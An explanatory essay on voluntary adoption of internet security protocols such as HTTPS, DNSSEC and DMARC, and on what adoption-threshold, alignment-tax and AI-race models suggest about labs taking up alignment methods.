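# Why competitors adopt safety techniques without being required to

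## Voluntary adoption, the security protocols and the AI labs

A security protocol is a shared set of rules that computers use to encrypt or authenticate the data they exchange. Most of the internet's security protocols are not required by any general law. Engineers publish a specification, and the people who run websites, networks and mail services decide whether to follow it. Some become nearly universal, while others remain mostly unused for decades.

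HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a web browser and a website, and nearly every site people visit now uses it. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's directory of names against forged entries, dates from 2005 and is still rare. Both work as designed, so quality alone can't explain the difference. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, attribute the slow uptake of secure protocols to practical and economic obstacles: price, difficult set-up, and benefits that arrive only once others join in. HTTPS itself looked like a failure for a long time. Its standard appeared in 2000, but for most of the next two decades sites used it mainly for payment pages. Roughly the same protocol stalled and then spread, which suggests that the causes lie largely outside the technology.

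Companies that train AI models face a similar choice. Researchers offer them techniques for making models behave as intended, and the law mostly lets the companies choose which ones to use.

### Gain, pressure and the expectation of a law

*Voluntary adoption* means taking up a technique that no law requires. The most obvious motive is self-interest. For example, a bank that encrypts its login page loses less money to fraud. Some people also adopt a technique because they think it is the right thing to do. Others give in to private pressure from customers, staff or a *gatekeeper*, a company such as a browser maker or mail provider that can penalise those who do not adopt. Some adopt early because they expect a law and want to avoid a rush to comply later.

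Voluntary adoption here means adoption for gain, out of conviction or under private pressure. It excludes adoption in expectation of a law, because competitors are then responding to the prospect of legislation, which shows little about what they do without it.

The line between voluntary and required adoption is still blurry. Early HTTPS use came mostly from online payments, where, as Bucknall and colleagues note, the card industry's own rules required it. Those rules weren't law, but a shop that wanted to take cards had about as much choice as if they had been. The US government later required its agencies to support HTTPS on every federal website by the end of 2016, which at most encouraged everyone else to do the same.

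In AI, too, it can be hard to tell how voluntary adoption is. A *safety framework* is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish such frameworks, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The promise was voluntary, but the developers made it in front of governments. California has since set transparency requirements for frameworks in a law known as SB 53. Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but its purpose is to help them comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. What a lab did before any law was expected is therefore much better evidence about voluntary adoption than what it did a few months before a deadline.

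### What "adopted" can mean

A website can have HTTPS in four senses. HTTPS is *available* if the server supports it and a visitor who types the secure address gets an encrypted page. It is *switched on* if the site sends everyone to the encrypted version by *default*, that is, without their having to choose it. It is *used* to the extent that visits run over it. It is *enforced* if someone blocks or penalises the alternative, as a browser does when it warns visitors away from an unencrypted page. Two surveys of the same protocol in the same year can report very different figures and both be right, if one counted servers that support it and the other counted visits that used it.

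Even when a security feature is switched on, it can offer less protection than it appears to. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, is a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside tools. In March 2025 its specification added an optional way for tool servers to control who may connect. Bucknall and colleagues cite a test in which 96.6 per cent of the servers using this option had a flaw in the step where a new client registers. The specification now favours another method, but it keeps the faulty one as a fallback so that older software still works.

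A count of published safety frameworks likewise measures adoption only in its weakest sense, because publishing a framework corresponds to "available". A developer goes further by running the tests the framework describes, and further still by holding back a model because of a bad result. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, and no standard external audit. They also cite a study which found that AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

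### Six pieces of security technology

When a browser opens a page over HTTPS, the browser and the site agree on a secret key and encrypt what follows, so that an eavesdropper on the same wireless network cannot read or alter the page. To show the browser that it has reached the right site, the site presents a *certificate*, a file in which an organisation trusted by browser makers confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular name. The hosting company controls these security settings on a *provider-managed* website, and the site's operator controls them on an *owner-managed* one.

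DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. Without a signature, an entry carries no proof of where it came from, so an attacker can insert a false one. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. The signature helps only if the server that looks up the name for the user checks it.

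RPKI, short for Resource Public Key Infrastructure, does something similar for routes. The internet is made up of separate networks that announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. A false announcement, whether malicious or caused by a typing error, can send traffic to the wrong place. With RPKI, the holder of a block signs a statement naming the network that may announce it, and other networks can discard announcements that contradict the statement.

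DMARC deals with forged email, which is possible because anyone can write any address in the "From" line of a message. Under DMARC, the owner of a domain publishes a policy on whether messages that use the domain's name but fail a check of their origin should be delivered anyway, treated as suspicious, or rejected. Mail providers then apply the policy to incoming mail.

Post-quantum cryptography replaces methods that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. *Post-quantum key exchange* protects the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. It is useful before such a computer exists, because an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it later. *Post-quantum signatures* protect the step that proves identity. Early adopters gain less from these, because a forger would need the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. The change also affects every organisation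 that issues or checks certificates.

| Technology | What it protects | Who has to act | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Web pages in transit | Site operator or hosting company; browser makers | Visitors and the site |
| DNSSEC | Entries in the directory of names | Domain owner signs; lookup servers check | Users whose lookup server checks, and the domain owner |
| RPKI | Routes between networks | Address holder signs; other networks check | The address holder and anyone sending it traffic |
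| DMARC | The sender's name on email | Domain owner sets a policy; mail providers apply it | Recipients, and the organisation that forgers imitate |
| Post-quantum key exchange | Today's traffic against later decryption | Browser makers and server operators | Both ends of the connection |
| Post-quantum signatures | Proof of identity against later forgery | Certificate issuers, browser makers, site operators | Anyone who relies on a certificate, mostly in future |

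The people who do the work of adopting a technique often don't benefit from it, or benefit only if others do some work too. A domain owner who signs with DNSSEC gains nothing until lookup servers check signatures, and the operators of those servers have little reason to check while few domains are signed. The *adoption threshold* is the share of others who must already have adopted a technique before the next party gains by adopting it. A technique has *incremental deployability* if early adopters gain something even when nobody else adopts it. Designers have often neglected this. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, a memo for the Internet Architecture Board, observes that many protocols had no plan for a smooth changeover. A *champion*, a person or organisation that puts its own effort into getting others to adopt a technique, can sometimes make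 up for this neglect.

### AI labs and alignment methods

An *AI lab* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In pre-training, the lab trains a model on enormous quantities of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to give useful answers. *Post-training* is the further training that turns the base model into a product. Bengio and colleagues describe its main methods as further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward depends on which answers people prefer.

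An *alignment method* is a technique for making an AI model behave as its developers and users intend. *The AI Alignment Paradox* counts both instruction training and learning from feedback among the results of alignment research. Much of this work happens in post-training, though a lab can also filter dangerous material out of the data beforehand. A safety framework constrains the company's decisions rather than changing the model.

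An alignment method can work in one lab's model whether or not a rival uses it, whereas the signatures in a security protocol are useful only if the other party checks them. The obstacle to adopting an alignment method is therefore more likely to be its cost.

### The alignment tax

That cost is usually called the *alignment tax*, whether it is lower capability or extra computing power, money or time. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky came up with the idea and the researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* entry warns that "tax" can mislead, because the cost need not be financial. At one extreme, the entry explains, there is no tax and a developer has no reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the aligned system is useless. For cases in between,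 Christiano sees two ways forward, which are to persuade developers to accept the tax or to reduce it.

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already divided competitiveness into performance, cost and date. Leike measures lost performance as the extra computing power an aligned model needs in use to match the unaligned one. If the lab must always generate two answers and keep the better, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent, though counting only the extra runs, as in the first example, gives 30. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, added 5 to 20 per cent to the development cost of GPT-3,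 the model it was built on. The delay was about nine months at first and about three once the team could reuse its data and code.

The overall safety tax can be low even if a precaution makes some actions much more expensive. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* calculates that multiplying the cost of one action in a thousand by 100 adds roughly 10 per cent to the total. A lab can limit a precaution this way only if it can tell in advance which actions are dangerous.

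The alignment tax is negative if the technique improves the product. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, offers RLHF as its main example because the method made models both less toxic and more useful. One commenter objected that a model rewarded only for helpfulness, and not for harmlessness, would probably be even more capable. The authors replied that in RLHF the improvement is integral to how the technique works. Much of this disagreement is about the baseline. The tax on RLHF is negative compared with the raw base model, but it may well be positive compared with the best product the same method could yield without its safety component. The second comparison matters whenever a lab can use the helpfulness training without the safety component.

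Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, found no mathematical definition of the term and proposed one for the performance part. A model's internal state at a given layer is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in that space, a vector $v^*$ of length one, and that capabilities span a subspace $C$. The tax rate is

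$$\tau = \lVert P_C v^* \rVert^2,$$

where $P_C v^*$ is the part of the safety direction that lies inside the capability subspace. Suppose training may shift the model's state by at most a distance $B$. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability untouched is then $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. At $\tau = 0$ the whole budget can go to safety for free, and at $\tau = 0.36$ four-fifths of it can.

The quantity $\tau$ measures how entangled safety and capability are, but squaring removes the sign, so it doesn't show whether gains in safety raise or lower capability. A value of $\tau = 1$ fits a model in which every gain in safety reduces capability, and also one in which every gain in safety increases it. Young treats the second case separately, as a negative tax. The theory also leaves out money and time, which a lab may care about just as much.

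### How the labs compete

How large a tax a lab can bear depends on its rivals. Labs compete on release dates, and Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will slow development only together with the rest of the industry. Labs also compete on benchmarks, standardised tests whose scores let buyers compare models quickly, though a good score does not reliably predict performance in real use.

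Customers can leave quickly. Around 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, and Leike points out that switching costs are particularly low for customers who build on a model through a programming interface. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts this freedom with the lab's commitment to spend billions on computing power, which it must pay even if demand slows. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent over three months, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz calls this disappointing and links it to a period when the company's models compared poorly with others in practical use.

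Staff can also leave, and sometimes they start a competitor. A group of former OpenAI researchers started Anthropic in 2021. The labs also draw on the same pool of investors, from which Anthropic has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count. When Anthropic first filed to go public in June 2026, ahead of OpenAI, analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* argued that going first could be decisive, because investors might not want two such offerings at once.

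## When adopting pays: cost, benefit and the number of other adopters

The benefit of adopting many security protocols depends on how many others have already adopted them. In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) built a simple model of the adoption decision to learn how DNSSEC, then a year-old standard, could spread.

### The decision to adopt

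Let $A$ be the set of users who have adopted a technique. User $i$ pays a fixed cost $c_i$ to join them and gets a benefit $b_i(A)$, where $A$ now includes user $i$. The user adopts if

$$b_i(A) > c_i.$$

The benefit never falls as $A$ grows. Users can see who has adopted, can switch instantly and lose nothing by waiting, so each waits until adopting would immediately leave them better off. A technique therefore spreads through a group only if its members can adopt it in some order where each one gains from adopting, given only the earlier adopters.

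Sometimes no order of adoption lets every firm profit when it joins. Suppose ten firms could each adopt a technique at a cost of 4.5, and each adopter gains 1 for every other adopter. If all ten adopt, each gains 9, a net gain of 4.5. But the first firm to adopt would pay 4.5 and gain nothing until others joined, so all ten wait. Five firms would have to join at a loss before a sixth could join at a profit. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

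Some users would lose even if everyone adopted, perhaps because their costs are unusually high. Their adoption can still be worth it for the group as a whole. In principle, those who gain could pay them to adopt, but the gains often go to so many people, in such small amounts, that nobody can collect the money.

### A worked example

Calculating an adoption threshold requires a definite benefit curve. Ozment and Schechter assume that everyone gets the same benefit and that only the fraction of users who have adopted, $x$, matters. They take their curve from Odlyzko and Tilly, who argued that each new member adds less to a network than the one before:

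$$B(x) = \ln(1 + Qx), \qquad Q = e^M - 1.$$

$M$ is the benefit to each user once everybody has adopted, since $B(1) = \ln(e^M) = M$. Take $M = 3$, in arbitrary units, and a cost of 1.5. Universal adoption would leave every user 1.5 better off. Adopting breaks even at the $x$ for which $B(x) = 1.5$, which is

$$x = \frac{e^{1.5} - 1}{e^{3} - 1} \approx 0.18.$$

Below 18 per cent nobody joins, and above it everybody does. Anything that adds to the benefit or reduces the cost lowers this threshold.

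| Case | Adopting pays when | Adoption threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1.5 | $B(x) > 1.5$ | 18% |
| Cost of 1.5, with a bundled extra worth 0.5 | $B(x) > 1.0$ | 9% |
| Cost cut to 0.5 | $B(x) > 0.5$ | 3% |
| Cost of 1.5, with a bundled extra worth more than 1.5 | always | none |

The curve is steepest at the start, so a small extra benefit can lower the threshold a lot. One worth a third of the cost halves it. This effect depends on the curve's assumed shape. If every new adopter added the same amount, as in the older Metcalfe's law, the threshold would start at 50 per cent and the same extra benefit would lower it only to 33 per cent. Even a threshold of 3 per cent can be a serious obstacle. When Ozment and Schechter wrote, .com alone had 40 million registered names, so more than a million site owners would have had to go first at a loss.

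The bootstrapping problem also depends on people looking only at who has adopted so far. Ozment and Schechter contrast their model with an earlier one by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, in which firms act on what they expect others to do. In that model, if the firms are all alike and everyone knows it, they always move to the better standard. Farrell and Saloner attribute failures to switch to incomplete information. If they are right, a credible announcement that others are about to adopt can partly substitute for actual adoption.

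### Why authentication is harder

Protocols that prove who sent something face an extra difficulty. An unsigned email may come from a forger, or from an honest sender who hasn't adopted signing. If a mail server accepts unsigned mail, a forger only has to leave the signature off, so checking signatures achieves very little. If the server rejects unsigned mail, it loses contact with everyone who hasn't adopted signing.

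The adopter's cost is therefore the price of the technique plus the value of the contacts it gives up, and that value shrinks as others adopt. If losing contact with everybody would cost 2 in the example above, and this loss falls proportionally as adoption rises, the threshold rises from 18 per cent to about 54 per cent.

Ozment and Schechter propose giving recipients a reliable way to find out which senders sign their messages, so that they can reject unsigned messages from those senders and accept them from everyone else. In SSH, a protocol for controlling a remote computer, the user's software records which machines have proved their identity and requires them to do so again on later connections. This works because people mostly connect to the same few machines, usually inside their own organisation. It would work less well for web browsing, because people are always visiting new sites.

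The policies that domain owners publish under DMARC make the same information public for email, but many owners ask for little. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, examined the million most popular domains on 18 July 2026 and found 458,467 with a DMARC record. The owners of only 46.9 per cent of those domains told recipients to reject all failing mail or treat it as suspicious. The most common record, identical across 58,064 domains, contains no request for action or reports.

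Some of this is caution, because a domain owner who has set up the checks wrongly and asks for rejection will lose legitimate mail. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends starting with a policy of no action plus reports, and tightening it later. Berezin thinks many owners copied a starter record to satisfy a checklist and never came back to it. The bare records fit Berezin's explanation better, because an owner who planned to tighten the policy would want the reports.

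False alarms create a similar problem for the people who do the checking. Trammell (2018), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, argues that users will switch off a security check if it fails much more often because of mistakes than because of attacks. They are most tempted to do so when the mistake is someone else's and they can't fix it. If one connection in 10,000 fails because of a misconfiguration and one in ten million because of an attack, the user sees a thousand false alarms for every real one. Adopting the check may then do the user more harm than good, however many others have adopted it.

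### Ways to get past the threshold

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to overcome the bootstrapping problem. One is a full mandate, which penalises everyone who does not adopt. Avoiding the penalty becomes part of the benefit of adopting, so if the first adopter gains nothing else, the penalty has to exceed the cost of adopting. They rule out a full mandate for the internet as a whole because no government can impose it worldwide.

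A partial mandate requires only some users to adopt a technique, in the hope that this will raise adoption enough to make it worthwhile for the rest. It can greatly increase adoption among the users it covers. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC, and according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), adoption among them rose from about 14 per cent to over 91 per cent within 18 months. But other users may not follow. The card companies required online shops to use HTTPS, and this private partial mandate did not lead most of the web to adopt it. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates, compared with 40 million .com names.

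Bundling means offering the technique together with something else people want. The extra needs to be useful to early adopters, because later ones have enough reason to join anyway. Ozment and Schechter suggested pairing DNSSEC with a proposed record that would let a site tell browsers to insist on HTTPS. Without DNSSEC, an attacker could forge or hide that record, so a site that wanted the record had a reason to adopt DNSSEC too. Email authentication records made a weaker bundle because they already made forgery harder without DNSSEC.

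A bundled technique also spreads no faster than the technology it is bundled with. Engineers built IPsec, a protocol for securing any internet traffic, into IPv6, the new version of the internet's addressing system. But IPv6 was barely adopted from its standardisation in 1995 until 2009 (Guérin, 2018, *Network Technology Adoption*).

Sometimes one organisation is big enough to get most of a technology's benefit even if no one else adopts it. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, which then gave other people a reason to buy them. SSH spread in a similar way, because an administrator worried about stolen passwords could move a whole organisation to it and benefit almost at once. Many companies also used IPsec to connect staff to their internal networks, but this gave outsiders no new reason to adopt it, and general use did not follow.

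Several organisations can also agree to adopt together, but somebody has to recruit them, draft the agreement and make sure everyone keeps to it. Thaler adds that competitors may each fear losing customers if a change breaks something, and that an outside organiser can reduce this fear by getting them all to move at about the same time. The Internet Society, a non-profit, did this for the World IPv6 Launch. In an earlier trial, World IPv6 Day, participants had planned to turn IPv6 off at the end of the day, but some found no problems and left it on.

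Finally, subsidies can encourage adoption, either by paying individual adopters or by making the technique cheaper for all of them. The US Department of Homeland Security funded free software for DNSSEC. An HTTPS certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000 in 2006, and free certificates later became an important subsidy for all adopters.

Ozment and Schechter expected that a partial mandate, bundling and subsidies would together lead to widespread adoption of DNSSEC "by those who would benefit from it", though they didn't say how soon. Adoption has been low since then. Huston reports in *Is Infrastructure Security an Internet Market Failure?* that about 90 per cent of the million most popular domain names are unsigned, and that about 70 per cent of users use lookup servers that don't check signatures. Huston thinks that while DNSSEC coverage is partial, it adds nothing for an application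 that already uses HTTPS to confirm which site it has reached.

A weakness in how people use the model is that low adoption has two possible explanations, which look the same. The technique may be below its threshold, in which case a push might get it past. Or the benefit at full adoption, $M$, may be smaller than the cost, in which case there is no threshold to reach. The forecast for DNSSEC is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the people who haven't adopted it wouldn't have benefited.

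### What successful protocols had in common

The best-known practical advice comes from *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), a memo for the Internet Architecture Board, which gives long-range technical direction to internet standards work. The memo, which engineers usually call RFC 5218, counts a protocol as successful if it meets its original goals and many people use it.

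Thaler and Aboba put most weight on whether a protocol meets a real need at a reasonable cost and whether it can be deployed incrementally. They count retraining, interference with existing tools and changes to how a company makes money as costs, along with equipment. They say a protocol succeeds most easily when the people who have to install and manage it also gain the most from it. Even when a protocol benefits the internet as a whole, an organisation in the middle may have to do the work and gain nothing.

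One of their cases is network address translation, which lets several devices share one internet address. It had technical problems and broke some applications, but the people who installed it got the benefit themselves and didn't need anyone's cooperation, not even their internet provider's. Another case, multicast between networks, failed. It was meant to save capacity by sending one stream to many receivers, but every router along the way had to support it, while the applications got most of the benefit. It also threatened the income of the many internet providers that charged customers by the amount of data they sent.

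Free code often matters more to adoption than technical quality. In the 1980s and 1990s the internet's addressing protocol, IPv4, competed with IPX, which was arguably the better design at first. The US government had paid for a free implementation of IPv4, and many people think this is why it won. By contrast, WAP, an early system for bringing the web to mobile phones, came with patent royalties and a $27,000 fee to take part in its maintenance. It lost to more open competitors.

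Good design and even good security had little effect on early success in these cases. WEP, the first common encryption for wireless networks, spread even though it used its cipher badly, because each network could turn it on independently and there was no alternative. Thaler and Aboba think good design matters more later, when a protocol has to handle growth and attackers.

### How good the evidence is

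Thaler and Aboba say that a series of case studies suggested the factors and their relative importance. They print eight, which they call a sampling sufficient to justify their conclusions. Choosing cases this way makes it easy to find a pattern. They also knew whether each protocol had succeeded when they judged whether it had met "a real need", and anyone would probably say that a hugely popular protocol had. They acknowledge that successful protocols can lack some of the factors and that failed ones can have them, but they do not count how often either happens.

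Studying failures leads to similar advice. *Path Aware Networking* (ed. Dawkins, 2021) catalogues techniques that rely on information about the route data takes, most of which never spread. It concludes that benefits for early adopters will always matter for such techniques. The catalogue is hardly an independent test of this advice, because the engineers who contributed cases supplied their own explanations, the group settled which lessons were permanent by the "sense of the room", and the catalogue refers readers to Thaler and Aboba's memo for background.

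*A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (2017) covers about 250 internet standards documents and finds that protocols which need adoption across the whole internet face greater challenges. Guérin, who worked on the study, reports that competing with an established protocol and being incompatible with an earlier version also reduce a protocol's chance of success. The study's model gave IPv6 a 1.5 per cent chance of success. It gave a 75 per cent chance to a hypothetical IPv6 that was backward compatible, needed no internet-wide adoption and required no changes to other protocols.

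In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) reran the analysis with more information about 155 of the documents. Protocols that might require updates across the entire internet had about a third of the odds of deployment. Protocols that needed support only at the two ends of a connection had about 1.8 times the odds. McQuistin and colleagues say their results broadly support the 2008 memo. But they tested almost 50 features and counted any result significant at the 10 per cent level as a finding, so about five would pass by chance. Requiring changes to others, the factor that mattered most in Guérin's experiments with IPv6, had no measurable effect.

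In an early analysis of the same kind, *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?*, Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin (2015) found that among new protocols for applications and for carrying data between computers, security extensions were the most likely to fail. In the later results that Guérin reports, however, improving security helped protocols for routing and network operations. The value of security probably depends a lot on who is adopting it.

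The evidence for incremental deployability is decent, because the case studies and the statistics agree and there is an obvious mechanism. The exact ranking of the other factors is much less reliable. Nobody in this literature has measured $b_i$ and $c_i$ for a real population before a rollout and then checked the predicted threshold. Guérin says such models can offer only "broad guidelines not design recipes", and Thaler warns that wishful thinking can distort an analysis of other people's incentives.

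### Rivals and alignment methods

The model leaves out competition between users, so one user's adoption never makes another worse off, and nobody loses customers by adopting first. Either assumption could be wrong for AI labs, which compete on speed and capability.

Many alignment methods also have no network effect, since they work in one lab's model whether or not rivals use them. The benefit $b_i(A)$ is then a constant, $b_i$, so there is no adoption threshold, and the number of other adopters doesn't affect whether the method is worthwhile for a lab.

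This changes which measures are useful. A mandate on three labs, or a coalition, gives a fourth lab no new reason to adopt except through competition. Bundling and subsidies still work because they directly change the lab's own benefit and cost. If a method is worth 1 to a lab and costs 1.5, no number of other adopters will make adoption worthwhile, but a bundled extra worth more than 0.5 will.

Thaler and Aboba's advice about matching costs to benefits is especially relevant here because $b_i$ includes only what the lab itself gains. If a method mainly prevents harm to people outside the company, $b_i$ leaves out most of its value.

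## What competition does to the decision

A technique can be worth more than it costs to a group of competitors and still be a loss for each one that adopts it. Suppose that two labs each earn 10. A safety technique costs its adopter 2, and each adoption saves both labs 1.5, because an accident at either one would hurt both, for instance by putting customers off AI in general. What a lab earns then depends on both choices:

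| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab adopts** | 11 | 9.5 |
| **Lab does not adopt** | 11.5 | 10 |

A lab that adopts the technique pays 2 and gets back 1.5, so it ends up 0.5 worse off whatever its rival does. Neither lab therefore adopts, and each earns 10, although each would earn 11 if both adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in the bootstrapping problem, a lab still loses 0.5 by adopting after its rival has.

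### Ways out of the dilemma

The simplest solution is a cheaper technique. If the cost falls to 1, a lab gains 0.5 by adopting it, whether or not its rival does. Both labs then adopt it and earn 12, without having to trust each other.

Customers can also change the outcome if they can see which lab is safer. Suppose their choices shift 1 unit of profit from the less safe lab to the safer one. A lab that adopts alone now earns 10.5 instead of 9.5. A lab that doesn't adopt when its competitor does now earns 10.5 instead of 11.5, but it would earn 11 by adopting. Both labs therefore adopt. Neither is then safer, so no profit shifts, but either would lose customers if it dropped the technique. Any shift of more than 0.5 is enough to make both adopt.

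Or the labs can agree that both will adopt the technique. Each could still gain 0.5 by secretly breaking the agreement, so each needs a way to check on the other. If one lab cheats and its rival finds out and stops too, the cheating lab earns 10 instead of 11 in every later period. Cheating then benefits a lab only if its rival is slow to detect it or the lab cares little about the future. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that labs coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom, though antitrust law may limit what they can agree to.

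Labs face a dilemma only if the technique saves its adopter less than it costs. If each adoption saved both labs 2.5, each would adopt for its own sake. Writers on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, disagree about which case applies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race is not really a prisoner's dilemma, because racing increases the racer's own risks and makes opponents more likely to race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because it would harm everyone equally and so doesn't affect a player's choice between going first and letting a rival go first.

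I think much of this turns on whether one party's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely.

In the two-lab game, a lab that adopts the safety technique loses 2 but gets 1.5 back because adoption makes an accident less likely. If the rival would cause the same accident anyway, the adopter loses the full 2.

### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the standard model of an AI race, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus $s$, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

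A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e=1$, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability $1/n$. In equilibrium the two effects balance:

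$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams choose $s = 0.5$ and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 per cent for five.

The teams would do better if they all took more precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two teams at full enmity, the formula gives 0.25 in equilibrium and 0.5 if both take full precautions.

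Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows how capable all the teams are, the chance of disaster in the same example rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. The leader then takes only the precautions it can without losing its lead, so it takes very few when the second team is close behind.

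The model has a single race with one winner. AI labs have so far released one model after another and often overtaken each other, so losing once does less harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds. Safe developers spend more and move more slowly, while unsafe ones risk a setback that hurts only themselves.

### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of paid volunteers play a race of this kind, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per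 cent chance of being the last.

The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But winners could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The expected earnings below follow from these rules for a race of nine rounds, the average length.

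| Maximum setback risk | Unsafe choices after round one | Expected earnings, both always Safe | Expected earnings, both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

At the highest risk, two players who always chose Safe could expect about nine times the payoff of two who always chose Unsafe, but people still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

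Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their risk preferences, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict what they did in the race. The finding in the paper's title comes from later, exploratory analysis.

The clearest pattern in that analysis is copying. The odds that a player chose Unsafe roughly doubled when the rival had just done so. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the association is less than half as strong and is not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

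The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both had played Safe in the previous round, but this result is only just significant, and not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, those who were behind had a lower estimated chance of choosing Unsafe again.

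Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. Setbacks also hurt only the participant who had them, whereas in the two-lab game each lab's carelessness hurts the other lab as well.

### The prize and the shared danger

A lab may race because it wants to be first, or because others bear much of the danger it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

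When the three labs race, they get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a shared limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

The difference comes from how much each lab demands in return for a month's delay. Gan adds up the danger over time into a total $H$, which gives a probability of catastrophe of $1-e^{-H}$. Labs acting together accept another month if it reduces $H$ by at least $r$, the monthly rate at which they discount future income. A racing lab accepts it only if the reduction is at least

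$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the industry could win, and $\kappa$ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds. With Gan's numbers, this is 8.3 per cent a month for a racing lab and 0.25 per cent for the labs together. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference.

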